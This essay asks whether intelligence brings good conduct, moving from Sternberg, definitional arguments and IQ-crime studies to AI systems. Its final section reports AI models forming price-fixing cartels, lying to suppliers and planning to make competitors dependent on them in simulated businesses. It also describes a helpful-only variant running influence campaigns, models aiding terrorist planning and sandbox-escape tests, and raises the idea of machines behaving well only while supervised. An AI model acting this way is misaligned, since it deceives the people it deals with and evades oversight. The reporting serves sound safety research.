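Sternberg has a better argument about whom society rewards. Schools and employers use tests of a few academic skills to decide who gets ahead. Sternberg and colleagues complain that this gives power to people who are good at solving relatively unimportant problems, and that these people then value the skills that got them there. The Irish Times' *Leaders need to rethink ‘intelligence’ in an increasingly ruptured world* (2026) applies his view to technology, where some men with very high IQs have built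 businesses that often divide people.

Sternberg argues that current intelligence tests already reflect values, in reply to critics who may say that intelligence should be a value-free idea. His team found that Yup'ik children in Alaska could take a dog sled across many miles of winter tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey that would kill most of their teachers. Ordinary intelligence tests don't measure this skill because somebody decided that completing a series of numbers mattered more. Sternberg asks why that decision is any less a matter of values than caring whether humanity survives.

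He is right that values influence what we measure, but they needn't influence the result. A doctor takes a patient's temperature because she cares about fever, but someone who doesn't care would get the same reading. Two people with opposite morals can likewise agree on whether a child finished the number series or reached the next village, though they may disagree about whether the child served the common good.

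The word "intelligence" also carries praise. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, calls it a "thick" concept, meaning it both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. He traces the link between mental ability and the right to rule back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. A generation later, Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued other virtues, such as piety, more highly. They returned to Aristotle's argument when they wanted to justify conquering other peoples.

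The modern word "intelligence" spread along with eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everybody. They tested 1.75 million US Army recruits during the First World War, and Carl Brigham used the results to put "Nordic" people at the top of a racial scale. He later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to stricter immigration laws. Those laws kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as the Nazis were gaining power.

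Cave finds the same reverence for intelligence in discussions of AI. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, including hard work and moral virtue.

Someone who agrees with Sternberg could argue that people will keep admiring whatever we call intelligent, so we should apply the word to something admirable. But Cave's history suggests a danger in this. The psychologists he describes did harm partly because they treated test scores as a measure of human worth. If goodness were part of the definition, people with high scores would have an even better excuse for thinking they deserved to rule. Cave wants people to notice how much judgment the word carries, but he doesn't propose a new definition or want to abandon the word.

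### True by stipulation

Let $C$ mean "is highly capable" and $G$ mean "is good", and suppose we define intelligence as $I^* = C \land G$. Then $I^* \to G$ is true by definition. But people wanted to know whether $C \to G$, and we can't learn that by choosing a definition.

If the definition of intelligence required good ends, and only 50 out of 1,000 highly capable systems were good, only those 50 would count as intelligent. Every intelligent system would then be good, but the other 950 systems would be as dangerous as before, and we would need another word for what makes them dangerous.

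The new definition would also make it harder to say who is intelligent. Sternberg lists nuclear weapons among the inventions that threaten our species, but he also mentions the argument that bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki saved more lives than it took. If intelligence had to serve good ends, we might have to settle that argument before we could say whether the physicists who designed the bomb were intelligent. In *A Tripartite Theory of the Nature of Dark Creativity*, Sternberg accepts that different systems of ethics lead to different views of which creative work is dark. Under the new definition, they would presumably also lead to different views of who is intelligent.

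Psychologists who study creativity define it as originality together with effectiveness. *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (2026) explains that a criminal's solution can have both. Psychologists call creativity "malevolent" when someone uses original ideas to harm people on purpose. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025) describes research on malevolent creativity as a move away from a "benevolence bias" and reports 182 papers on dark creativity in one database. If these psychologists had included good ends in the definition, they couldn't have described a terrorist's plan as creative.

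### Persuasive definitions

In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* includes his example of two people discussing a friend. One says that the friend lacks culture, because he has little education and no subtlety. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and therefore has far deeper culture than many others. The two may agree about what the friend is like, but the second speaker wants people to feel about imagination the way they already feel about culture.

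"A truly intelligent machine would serve the common good" can work in the same way. Listeners already admire intelligence, and the sentence attaches that admiration to benevolence. It may also reassure them about machines that are intelligent only in the old sense.

Persuasive definitions can be honest. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, gives the example of Gandhi, who reportedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated don't hate the victor. That definition is unlikely to mislead anyone. Aberdein considers such a definition legitimate if the speaker makes clear which theory it depends on and justifies it. When an argument depends on the definition, the speaker also needs a reason for giving the old word a new meaning instead of inventing a new one.

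Sternberg does quite well by this standard. He usually writes "adaptive intelligence" in full, and he defends it at length. He keeps the word "intelligence" because early psychologists defined it as adaptation to the environment. But this supports only part of his definition, because adaptation and the common good can conflict. A conqueror who killed his rivals and fathered hundreds of children would have spread his genes successfully. A machine that covered a continent with computers for its own use would change its environment to suit itself, which Sternberg counts as a form of adaptation. He needs a moral premise to get from adaptation to the common good, and the early psychologists' definitions don't supply one.

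He may not think that any definition is uniquely correct. According to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024), he has compared the search for such a definition to the search for the Holy Grail. If that is his view, people can choose between his definition and the dictionary's according to their needs.

### What is left when we drop the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns the advice to drop a disputed word into a test, which he calls the method of elimination:

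1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, they have a real disagreement and can discuss that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They all agree about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so once we ban the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

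Chalmers warns that the test can fail if a word is so basic that we can't state the disagreement without it. This might happen with "good", but it doesn't seem to happen with "intelligent", since we can talk instead about what someone can learn or plan, and whether they care what happens to other people.

Suppose one person calls Kaczynski intelligent and another denies it because he murdered people. Both can agree that he was very able and did not serve the common good. If that is all they meant, they disagree only about the word "intelligent". But a follower of Socrates may deny that Kaczynski was intelligent because she thinks a man with his abilities would have stopped if he had understood what was worth having. That disagreement would remain even if nobody used the word, because it is about whether understanding what is good leads people to do it.

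Whether we call a machine intelligent can have practical consequences. Suppose a developer's new system designs drugs and writes software better than any human expert. The developer calls it intelligent, while a critic says it won't be intelligent until it serves the common good. If they set the word aside, they may agree about everything the system can do. They may still disagree about whether it would help a user poison a reservoir, or whether making it more capable would make it more likely to refuse. They would have to test the system to settle either question.

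Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own subscript. Intelligence₁ could be the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, and intelligence₂ could be that capacity used for the common good. Without the subscripts, a company might reason that its system is intelligent because it has passed difficult exams, and that it therefore serves the common good because intelligent systems do. The subscripts make the mistake obvious, because the exams show intelligence₁, while only intelligence₂ guarantees that the system serves the common good.

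Some of the remaining disagreement may be what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude, as distinct from disagreement in belief. In one of his examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a boy and his mother agree about the dangers of football, but he wants to play and she doesn't want him to. Two people could likewise agree about what an entrance exam measures but disagree about whether a university should use it to choose students.

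Sternberg's strongest point is about what we should reward, and he can make it without redefining intelligence. Chalmers agrees that a dispute about a word can matter when the word carries approval or blame, as "torture" does. Calling only helpful systems intelligent might change what engineers try to build, but they could also keep the old definition and stop treating intelligence as the main thing worth having.

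### Measuring more than capability

Sternberg and colleagues propose a test of adaptive intelligence that would score people against a fixed standard instead of ranking them against one another, because someone who pollutes less than the neighbours may still pollute a lot. The same reasoning applies to machines, because a system that deceives its users less often than its rivals do may still deceive them often.

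The questions would be about major world problems. To choose topics, the team took 40 United Nations priorities and searched for them on eight websites, including those of six American newspapers. The topics with the most agreement were health, children, food, water and population. Experts would judge how creative, logical, practical and wise each answer was. The team admits that its sources may reflect the biases of richer countries, and that who sets the standards matters a great deal.

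Such a test would reward people for thinking about other people's welfare, which IQ tests don't do. But it would measure what they propose, not what they would do. A swindler could write an excellent plan for supplying clean water and then steal the money. A language model could also write a good plan without caring whether anyone had water. To learn about benevolence, researchers would also have to look at behaviour, preferably when the person or machine had something to gain by behaving badly.

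Reporting the results separately would also help. A machine that scored 10 for ability and 4 for its treatment of people would average 7, the same as a machine that scored 7 for both. Anyone choosing between them to run a water supply would want to know the separate scores.

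## What studies of people show about intelligence and good conduct

Famous cases like Kaczynski's can't show whether intelligent people behave better or worse than others on average. To find out, researchers need test scores and records of conduct for thousands of people. Most studies measure intelligence by IQ scores. They measure conduct by criminal convictions, because nobody has a test of benevolence that works for so many people. Both measures are rough, because an IQ test covers only some of what people can learn and do, and a person can treat others cruelly for years without breaking the law. Psychologists scale IQ scores to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

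### Convictions in Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden are good places for this research because their armies have tested the intelligence of most young men and the authorities keep thorough records of convictions. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) studied 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. Their main result, as quoted in Thompson's blog post *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015), was that men in the three lowest of nine score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the three highest. The pattern was much the same for verbal, mathematical and spatial scores, and for each of the nine measures of offending from official records.

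The relation between test scores and offending was close to a straight line, apart from small bends at the ends. Men in the second-lowest group offended slightly more than those in the lowest. Thompson suggests this may be because carers supervise some of the lowest scorers. Among the highest scorers, the decline in offending levelled off or even reversed slightly. Stewart-Williams notes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the records cover only ages 15 to 21, so they miss crimes that people commit later, such as company fraud. One of Thompson's commenters adds that men who were exempt from military service, or chose civilian service, did not take the test.

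Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) followed men for much longer. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, they linked army test scores to court records for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. They counted convictions for violent crimes such as homicide, assault, robbery and arson up to 2009, when the oldest men were 48. They left out sexual offences, which may have different causes.

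Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6% had a violent conviction. These men averaged 3.9 on the army's nine-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the others. One point on that scale is worth 7.5 IQ points, so the gap is about 10 IQ points, or 0.72 standard deviations. (Frisell and colleagues write in their conclusion that the gap is more than a standard deviation, but their own table doesn't support that.)

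They modelled the chance of a conviction as

$$P(\text{convicted}) = \Phi(a + b\,s),$$

where $s$ is a man's test score, $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated from the data, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. They estimated $b$ at −0.19. For a man whose risk is 6.6%, this means that 15 more IQ points go with a risk of about 3.0%.

### Detection, family, school and self-control

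Some of this gap may come from who gets caught. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that violent offenders with less ability are easier to identify, more truthful and worse at handling interrogations. The rate of convictions in a group depends both on how many people offend and on how many of the offenders the courts convict:

$$\frac{\text{convicted}_{\text{low}}}{\text{convicted}_{\text{high}}} = \frac{\text{offend}_{\text{low}}}{\text{offend}_{\text{high}}} \times \frac{\text{caught}_{\text{low}}}{\text{caught}_{\text{high}}}$$

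If Finnish offenders with low scores were twice as likely to be caught as those with high scores, the ratio of 3.6 would fall to 1.8 for actual offending. Detection could explain the whole difference only if low scorers were 3.6 times as likely to be caught. That seems unlikely, because researchers also find a link between low scores and crime when they ask people what crimes they have committed.

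Poverty seems to explain little of the association. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town where a boy lived, $b$ changed only from −0.19 to −0.18. But income in a single census year is a crude measure of childhood circumstances, so they also compared brothers, who share much more than their parents' income.

| Pairs compared | $b$ when ignoring family ties | $b$ between brothers | $b$ expected between brothers if nothing shared mattered |
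|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

The last column allows for errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so more of the difference between their scores comes from luck on the day, which makes ability look less important than it is. Test error doesn't fully explain why the estimates are weaker for brothers who grew up together. Something these brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them, therefore explains part of the link. With the estimate for full brothers, 15 more IQ points would lower a 6.6% risk to about 4.4%, instead of 3.0%.

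Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025) describes a study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a convicted parent. Those with higher cognitive ability were less likely to be convicted themselves, and the researchers saw the same pattern in the wider population.

Comparing brothers removes only part of the influence of genes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* reports on a study of over a million Swedish men, in which the sons of men with criminal records tended to have lower ability. The researchers attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share, rather than to a direct effect of the fathers' behaviour. If some genes affect both ability and crime, two people can differ in both without either difference causing the other.

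School could link low test scores to crime in two ways. A boy who struggles with lessons may give up on school and get into trouble. A boy already in trouble may skip lessons and make little effort on the test, so that his score understates his ability. School failure can't fully explain the link, since Frisell and colleagues cite evidence that children who score low before they start school already have more conduct problems.

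Self-control is probably the most important item on this list. People with lower intelligence test scores tend to act more on impulse, and a lot of crime is impulsive. It isn't clear whether intelligence improves self-control or the two just tend to occur together. Comparing brothers doesn't settle this, because impulsiveness runs in families about as strongly as ability does.

Self-control is different from benevolence. A man who holds back from punching a stranger because he might go to prison may care no more about the stranger than a man who throws the punch. Kant said that coolness makes a villain more dangerous, and a poisoner who plans for months has plenty of self-control. If intelligence prevents crime mainly by making people more patient, it prevents rash crimes far better than planned ones.

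### How many exceptions a tendency leaves

Suppose that IQ and the propensity to commit crime both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of −0.2 between them, and that the 5% of people with the highest propensity become offenders. Let $X$ be a person's IQ and $Y$ their propensity, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The top 5% are the people with $Y > 1.645$, and their average propensity is 2.06. Then

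$$E[X \mid Y > 1.645] = -0.2 \times 2.06 \approx -0.41,$$

so the average offender has an IQ of $100 - 15 \times 0.41 \approx 94$. The share of offenders with above-average IQs is

$$P(X > 0 \mid Y > 1.645) \approx 0.34.$$

In a town of 10,000 people, there would be 500 offenders, and about 170 of them would be above average in intelligence. The offending rate would be 6.6% in the less intelligent half of the town and 3.4% in the more intelligent half. A high score would therefore be some evidence that a person is not an offender, but it would not prove good character, since about 1.8% of people with an IQ of 130 would still be offenders.

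The real correlation may be somewhat stronger. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) gives the average IQ of offenders as about 8 points below 100. In this model, a correlation of −0.26 would produce that average. The Swedish estimate for violent crime, before adjusting for family background, corresponds to a correlation of about −0.35. At that correlation, a little under a quarter of the offenders would be above average in intelligence.

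These figures are some evidence that intelligence makes good conduct more likely, if avoiding conviction is a fair sign of good conduct.

### People with very high IQs

Large studies of conscripts contain few people with exceptional scores and put them all in one top category. James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, surveyed such people directly. His presentation *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) describes asking 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 whether they had committed any of 72 offences, and comparing their answers with those of 756 controls. The high-IQ group reported more crime, both in the share of people who had committed offences and in how often they had done so, which Oleson had not expected.

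This looks like the opposite of the Finnish and Swedish results, but he did not survey a random sample. According to Quartz, most of the people came from a society for people with very high IQs, and the rest were from elite colleges or prisons. Including prisoners would raise the group's crime rate however intelligence and crime are related, although there were only a few of them. Some IQs were also estimates based on education or occupation. The controls had an average IQ of 115.4, so the survey compares very intelligent people with fairly intelligent ones and shows little about people of average ability.

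The offences also differ in how much they reveal about character. They range from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and the white-collar crimes include copying copyrighted material and forging a signature. On Oleson's fitted line, the share of people who admitted to some white-collar crime rises by about 3 percentage points for each ten-point band of IQ. That rise could reflect office jobs and access to a photocopier as easily as bad character. Even the eight violent offences listed in a summary of Oleson and Chappell's paper include carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide. Someone who has attempted suicide needs help, and the attempt isn't evidence that they don't care about other people.

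Oleson's survey has an advantage over court records because it can include undetected crimes. It also fits the slight rise in crime at the top of the Finnish scale, although neither result is strong enough to show that crime becomes more common among the most intelligent people. The survey does show that very intelligent people sometimes commit serious crimes, and it adds to the doubt about extending the Finnish trend beyond the scores where researchers have plenty of data.

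### Callousness and manipulation

Personality tests come closer to measuring benevolence than convictions do, because convictions record what people did without showing whether they cared about others. This is especially true of tests for the "dark triad", psychologists' term for psychopathy (including a lack of empathy and remorse), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others, without firm moral standards) and narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate). All three involve some disregard for other people's welfare.

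It is tempting to think that manipulators must be clever, since manipulation sounds difficult. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found almost no connection:

| Trait | People tested | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.075 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 (not significant) |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 (not significant) |

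A correlation of −0.075 means that differences in intelligence account for about 0.6% of the variation in psychopathy. Most of this small link seems to come from the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime. The tendency to manipulate people with superficial charm was unrelated to intelligence. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, another meta-analysis, also found only a small association.

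The dark triad analysis also contains a discordant result, a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy in the pooled original data from seven of the studies, with 966 people in all. The paper suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation. But the people in these seven studies had high psychopathy scores and an average IQ of 93, and pooling groups that differ from each other could also produce a correlation. The analysis of 34,253 people is a better guide to the general population.

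Together with the conviction data, this suggests that intelligence has more to do with staying out of trouble than with caring about others. Railton suggests that people develop sensitivity to facts and sensitivity to others' needs together. If so, we would expect more intelligent people to be clearly less callous. These correlations give his idea very little support, although they don't rule out a connection at some basic level that nearly everyone reaches.

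### Cooperation in repeated games

Economists have also studied cooperation, a somewhat higher standard of good conduct than avoiding crime. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups with higher or lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar. The members of each group then played games with one another for points.

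One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 48, they get 48 | You get 12, they get 50 |
| You defect | You get 50, they get 12 | You get 25, they get 25 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more. But after each round there is some probability $\delta$ that the same two people play again. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect $48/(1-\delta)$ points in total. If you defect at once, you can expect $50 + 25\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

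$$\frac{48}{1-\delta} \ge 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge 0.08.$$

Against such a partner, defecting gains 2 points now but loses 23 in every later round, so it is a mistake even if the chance of another round is fairly small.

Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a large and lasting positive effect on cooperation in games where a player can gain quickly but lose in the long run. They compare the errors of less intelligent players with "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test, people read out letters from one side of a screen and must switch sides when a minus sign appears. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the same side.

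This is evidence that intelligence can improve how people treat one another, since both players end up better off. But a completely selfish player would have the same reason to cooperate, just as Kant's shopkeeper has a selfish reason to charge fair prices. Proto and colleagues assume that players of every level of intelligence have the same aim, an efficient outcome with roughly equal payoffs, and that the more intelligent ones are better at achieving it. They also tested groups that differed in agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, and found that it increased cooperation only for a while.

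An earlier experiment they describe is harder to explain by self-interest. In a trust game played only once, one person could send money to another, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more. When replying, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not. Because there was no later round, they could have kept everything without their partners retaliating. This looks more like fairness than calculation, although people may also bring habits into the laboratory from daily life, where they do meet the same people again.

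Cooperation also depends on what players know about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome when the difference in payoffs was small. Intelligence seems to help cooperation most when people assume their partners are about as intelligent as they are.

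### Should the human pattern reassure us about machines?

An optimist could argue that because more intelligent people tend to commit less crime and cooperate more, we should expect machines to behave better as they become more intelligent. On this view, anyone who says that intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines ought to explain why they seem to be related in people.

The correlation between intelligence and good conduct in people will carry over to machines only if its causes do, and several of the likely causes are missing in machines or work differently. The argument from people to machines is still worth answering, because people are the only highly intelligent beings that researchers have studied for over a century. It is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible.

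A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an agent harms someone when

$$T > S + F,$$

where $T$ is what the agent stands to gain, $S$ is its sympathy for the victim, and $F$ is the cost it foresees for itself. Take a man with $T = 5$, $S = 3$ and $F = 1$. He does the harm, because 5 is more than 4. If he were more intelligent, he might think about prison, his job and his reputation, so that $F$ rises to 3, and he would hold back because 5 is less than 6. Intelligence improves his conduct without changing his sympathy at all. Now take a machine with no sympathy that nobody can punish. It has $S = 0$, and $F$ stays at 0 however far ahead it looks, so it does the harm for any gain above zero.

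This model exaggerates the contrast, since developers can switch a machine off or retrain it, and an intelligent machine may take that into account. But it might then behave well only while it is supervised.

Some of the other causes are also more likely to apply to machines than others. Stewart-Williams points out that intelligent people have better opportunities, which makes crime less tempting, but a machine has no career to protect. Family background and shared genes have no obvious equivalent in a machine, except perhaps its training. Consistency in following rules is more likely to apply. A more capable machine might well forget its instructions less often, as the more intelligent players did. This would be valuable if the instructions were good, but it would make the machine more reliably harmful if they were bad.

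A study of conscripts compares people with one another, and nearly all of them have some sympathy and grew up among people they depended on. It can show what more intelligence does in such people, but not in a mind that started without any sympathy. The trend in the Finnish data also seems to bend near the top of the human range, so no one can safely extend it to a machine far above that range. If machines come to treat people as able players treated partners they knew to be less able, more intelligence could mean less cooperation with us.

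The studies should therefore make us only slightly more confident that intelligent machines will behave well, and mostly for machines that resemble people in relevant ways. A machine that learned sympathy from human writing might qualify, but we can only find out by studying the machines.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people seem to make the optimist's inference without noticing it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mainly British. (The sample sizes they list add up to 3,913, a negligible difference.) They preregistered all nine, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

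In most of the experiments, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI, and in some of these, other participants read about a man called Tom. Participants who learned that OmegaAI or Tom was highly intelligent expected it or him to be more moral. In one version, the agent went rapidly from very unintelligent to superhumanly intelligent, because of a breakthrough in machine learning for OmegaAI or a new pill for Tom. Participants expected the agent to become more moral too, and they expected this more of OmegaAI than of Tom.

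This inference could be reasonable if "moral" meant only moral competence, the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgments, since a more intelligent system may well be better at that. So in the later experiments, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral motivation, using questions about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has.

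In Study 2b, participants still rated the AI's moral motivation about 1.75 points higher on a seven-point scale when it became more intelligent, even though nothing in the description had given it a kinder goal. The effect size was $d = 1.07$, compared with 0.56 for Tom, where $d$ is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants' trust in the AI rose by a similar amount ($d = 1.05$), while their trust in Tom barely changed.

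The AI may at first have seemed too unintelligent to care about anything, so some of the increase may come from people thinking that it now had motives at all. The fairness question also covered whether the agent was unbiased and impartial, which partly depends on competence. But in Study 3, Myers and Everett asked directly how the gain in intelligence would change the agent, and people still expected more moral motivation from both the AI ($d = 0.92$) and Tom ($d = 0.89$). Participants may also have assumed that responsible developers would build ethics into any advanced AI. Myers and Everett think this explanation fits poorly because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence and people made the same inference about Tom.

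If people simply thought that smarter machines were nicer, they should also find them less dangerous. The results on danger were much less consistent:

| Study | What participants read about | Perceived danger from the more intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts' predictions of how intelligent future AI will be | Higher |
| Pilot B | An AI that was good or bad at vaccine research | Lower |
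| Pilots C and D | An AI that suddenly became more intelligent | Higher |
| 1a | An AI with very high or very low intelligence | No difference |
| 1b | An AI that suddenly became more intelligent | Did not fall |
| 2a | An AI very good or very bad at achieving its goals | No difference |
| 2b | An AI that suddenly became better at achieving its goals | Slightly lower ($d = -0.17$) |
| 3 | The same, with direct questions about how it would change | Higher ($d = 0.46$) |

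Studies 2b and 3 used much the same story but had opposite results. The fall in Study 2b is weak evidence, because the data fit "no change" about as well as they fit a fall. Pilot B is a special case, since an AI that helps develop vaccines sounds useful as well as intelligent.

Myers and Everett suggest that people realise a more capable AI could do more harm but also expect it to have better motives, and that the balance between these reactions depends on how the question is asked. In Study 3, people who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected less danger. So even people who worry about powerful AI may worry too little if they are relying on good motives that nobody has built into it.

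The participants may still be right about current machines. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgments, and they attribute this mainly to developers' deliberate safety work. If the public attributes it to intelligence instead, people may see less need for that work, and machines could then become more intelligent without becoming safer.

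## What AI systems show about capability and good conduct

AI systems offer a more direct way than army records to find out whether capability improves conduct. Researchers can compare dozens of models of different sizes. They can also copy a model, train the copy differently and give both versions the same tests, whereas nobody can raise the same person twice, once with kind teachers and once with cruel ones.

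### Moral judgment and model size

Larger language models agree more closely with people about moral dilemmas. The main evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about self-driving cars. In each scenario, the car can't avoid a crash, and the respondent chooses who dies. The scenarios vary nine factors, including how many characters are in danger, their ages, whether they are people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally.

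In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave such scenarios to 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most configurations judged 10,000 scenarios, but those that reasoned at length before answering judged 5,000.

For each factor $k$, Takemoto calculated an effect $a_k$, which is how much the factor changes the chance that the model spares someone. For example, the human effect for species is about 0.6, so participants were about 60 percentage points more likely to spare a character who was a person than one who was a pet. The distance between a model and the human participants is then

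$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(a_k^{\text{model}} - a_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2}.$$

Takemoto found that this distance shrinks with the number of parameters $S$ roughly as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human preferences, since $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$. A model must be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models, and larger models differ less from one another.

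Reasoning before answering helped too, mostly in small models. According to Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters and about 9% for one with 100 billion.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, had found a similar trend among the open models in a set of 52. But new versions of a model were not always closer to human preferences than old ones. Anthropic's update from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 moved Sonnet closer to those preferences but Haiku further away.

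Being close to human preferences also doesn't make a model right. The participants favoured fit people over large ones (0.2) and people of high social status over those of low status (0.3). A model that matched them on everything else but ignored fitness and status would have a distance of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$, although many people would consider it fairer. GPT-4's distance was greater because it saved people over pets almost every time. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure reflects the preferences of mostly Western participants and is not a universal moral standard.

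Capability may not cause the trend, either. Myers and Everett credit developers' safety work and add that a capable model without safety training does not show the same agreement with human morals. Takemoto's data can't test this, because he chose models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Models without that training often give unusable answers.

Still, safety training doesn't seem to fully explain this result. Developers probably don't spend much time teaching models whether a car should hit a pensioner or two dogs, which is one reason Takemoto chose the test. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, including what they would write about a car crash. Greater capability therefore probably improves moral judgment, at least in the sense of predicting what people would say.

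### Good answers and good behaviour

This is moral competence, and a model can have a lot of it without acting well. Choosing who dies in an imaginary crash doesn't interfere with any goal the model is pursuing. To learn about moral motivation, researchers have to put models in situations where bad behaviour would help them achieve a goal.

Andon Labs has models run simulated businesses. NeuronFeed reports that in one set of simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With only 12 runs per model, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to price-fixing.

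In its post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs also says that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs says that Fable 5 rationalised its behaviour more than any other model it had tested. That suggests a fair amount of moral competence, since a model that saw nothing questionable in a cartel would have no need to make excuses for it.

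As the models became more capable, their conduct improved and then worsened. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used similar tactics, Opus 4.8 largely stopped, and Fable 5 used them again. A steady effect of capability, good or bad, would not produce that pattern by itself.

### Similar capability, different conduct

If capability determined conduct, equally capable models would behave about equally well. Developers regularly make pairs of models that can be used to test this. Anthropic assessed both the normal version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and a "helpful-only" variant, which it trained to help with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. It did not make the variant less intelligent to get it to comply. The normal version refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The helpful-only variant ran covert influence campaigns well enough to reach the range that Anthropic associates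 with a threshold for harmful manipulation, though Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Copying a model can also separate its capability from its conduct. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic says that people who distill Claude without permission can reproduce its capabilities without its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

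Differences also appeared in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 seemed better aligned than Claude 4 Opus, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked worse than either Claude model, and gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks. The four OpenAI models were all in use at the same time and behaved quite differently, but this comparison is only suggestive because they were not equally capable.

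In a more recent test, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be sealed off, and deliberately left weaknesses in it. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping, so a well-behaved model would usually have to give up and say so. The table combines the escape rates from Help Net Security with capability scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names, Mythos and Fable, with stricter safeguards on Fable. The escape rates are for Mythos and the capability scores are for Fable.

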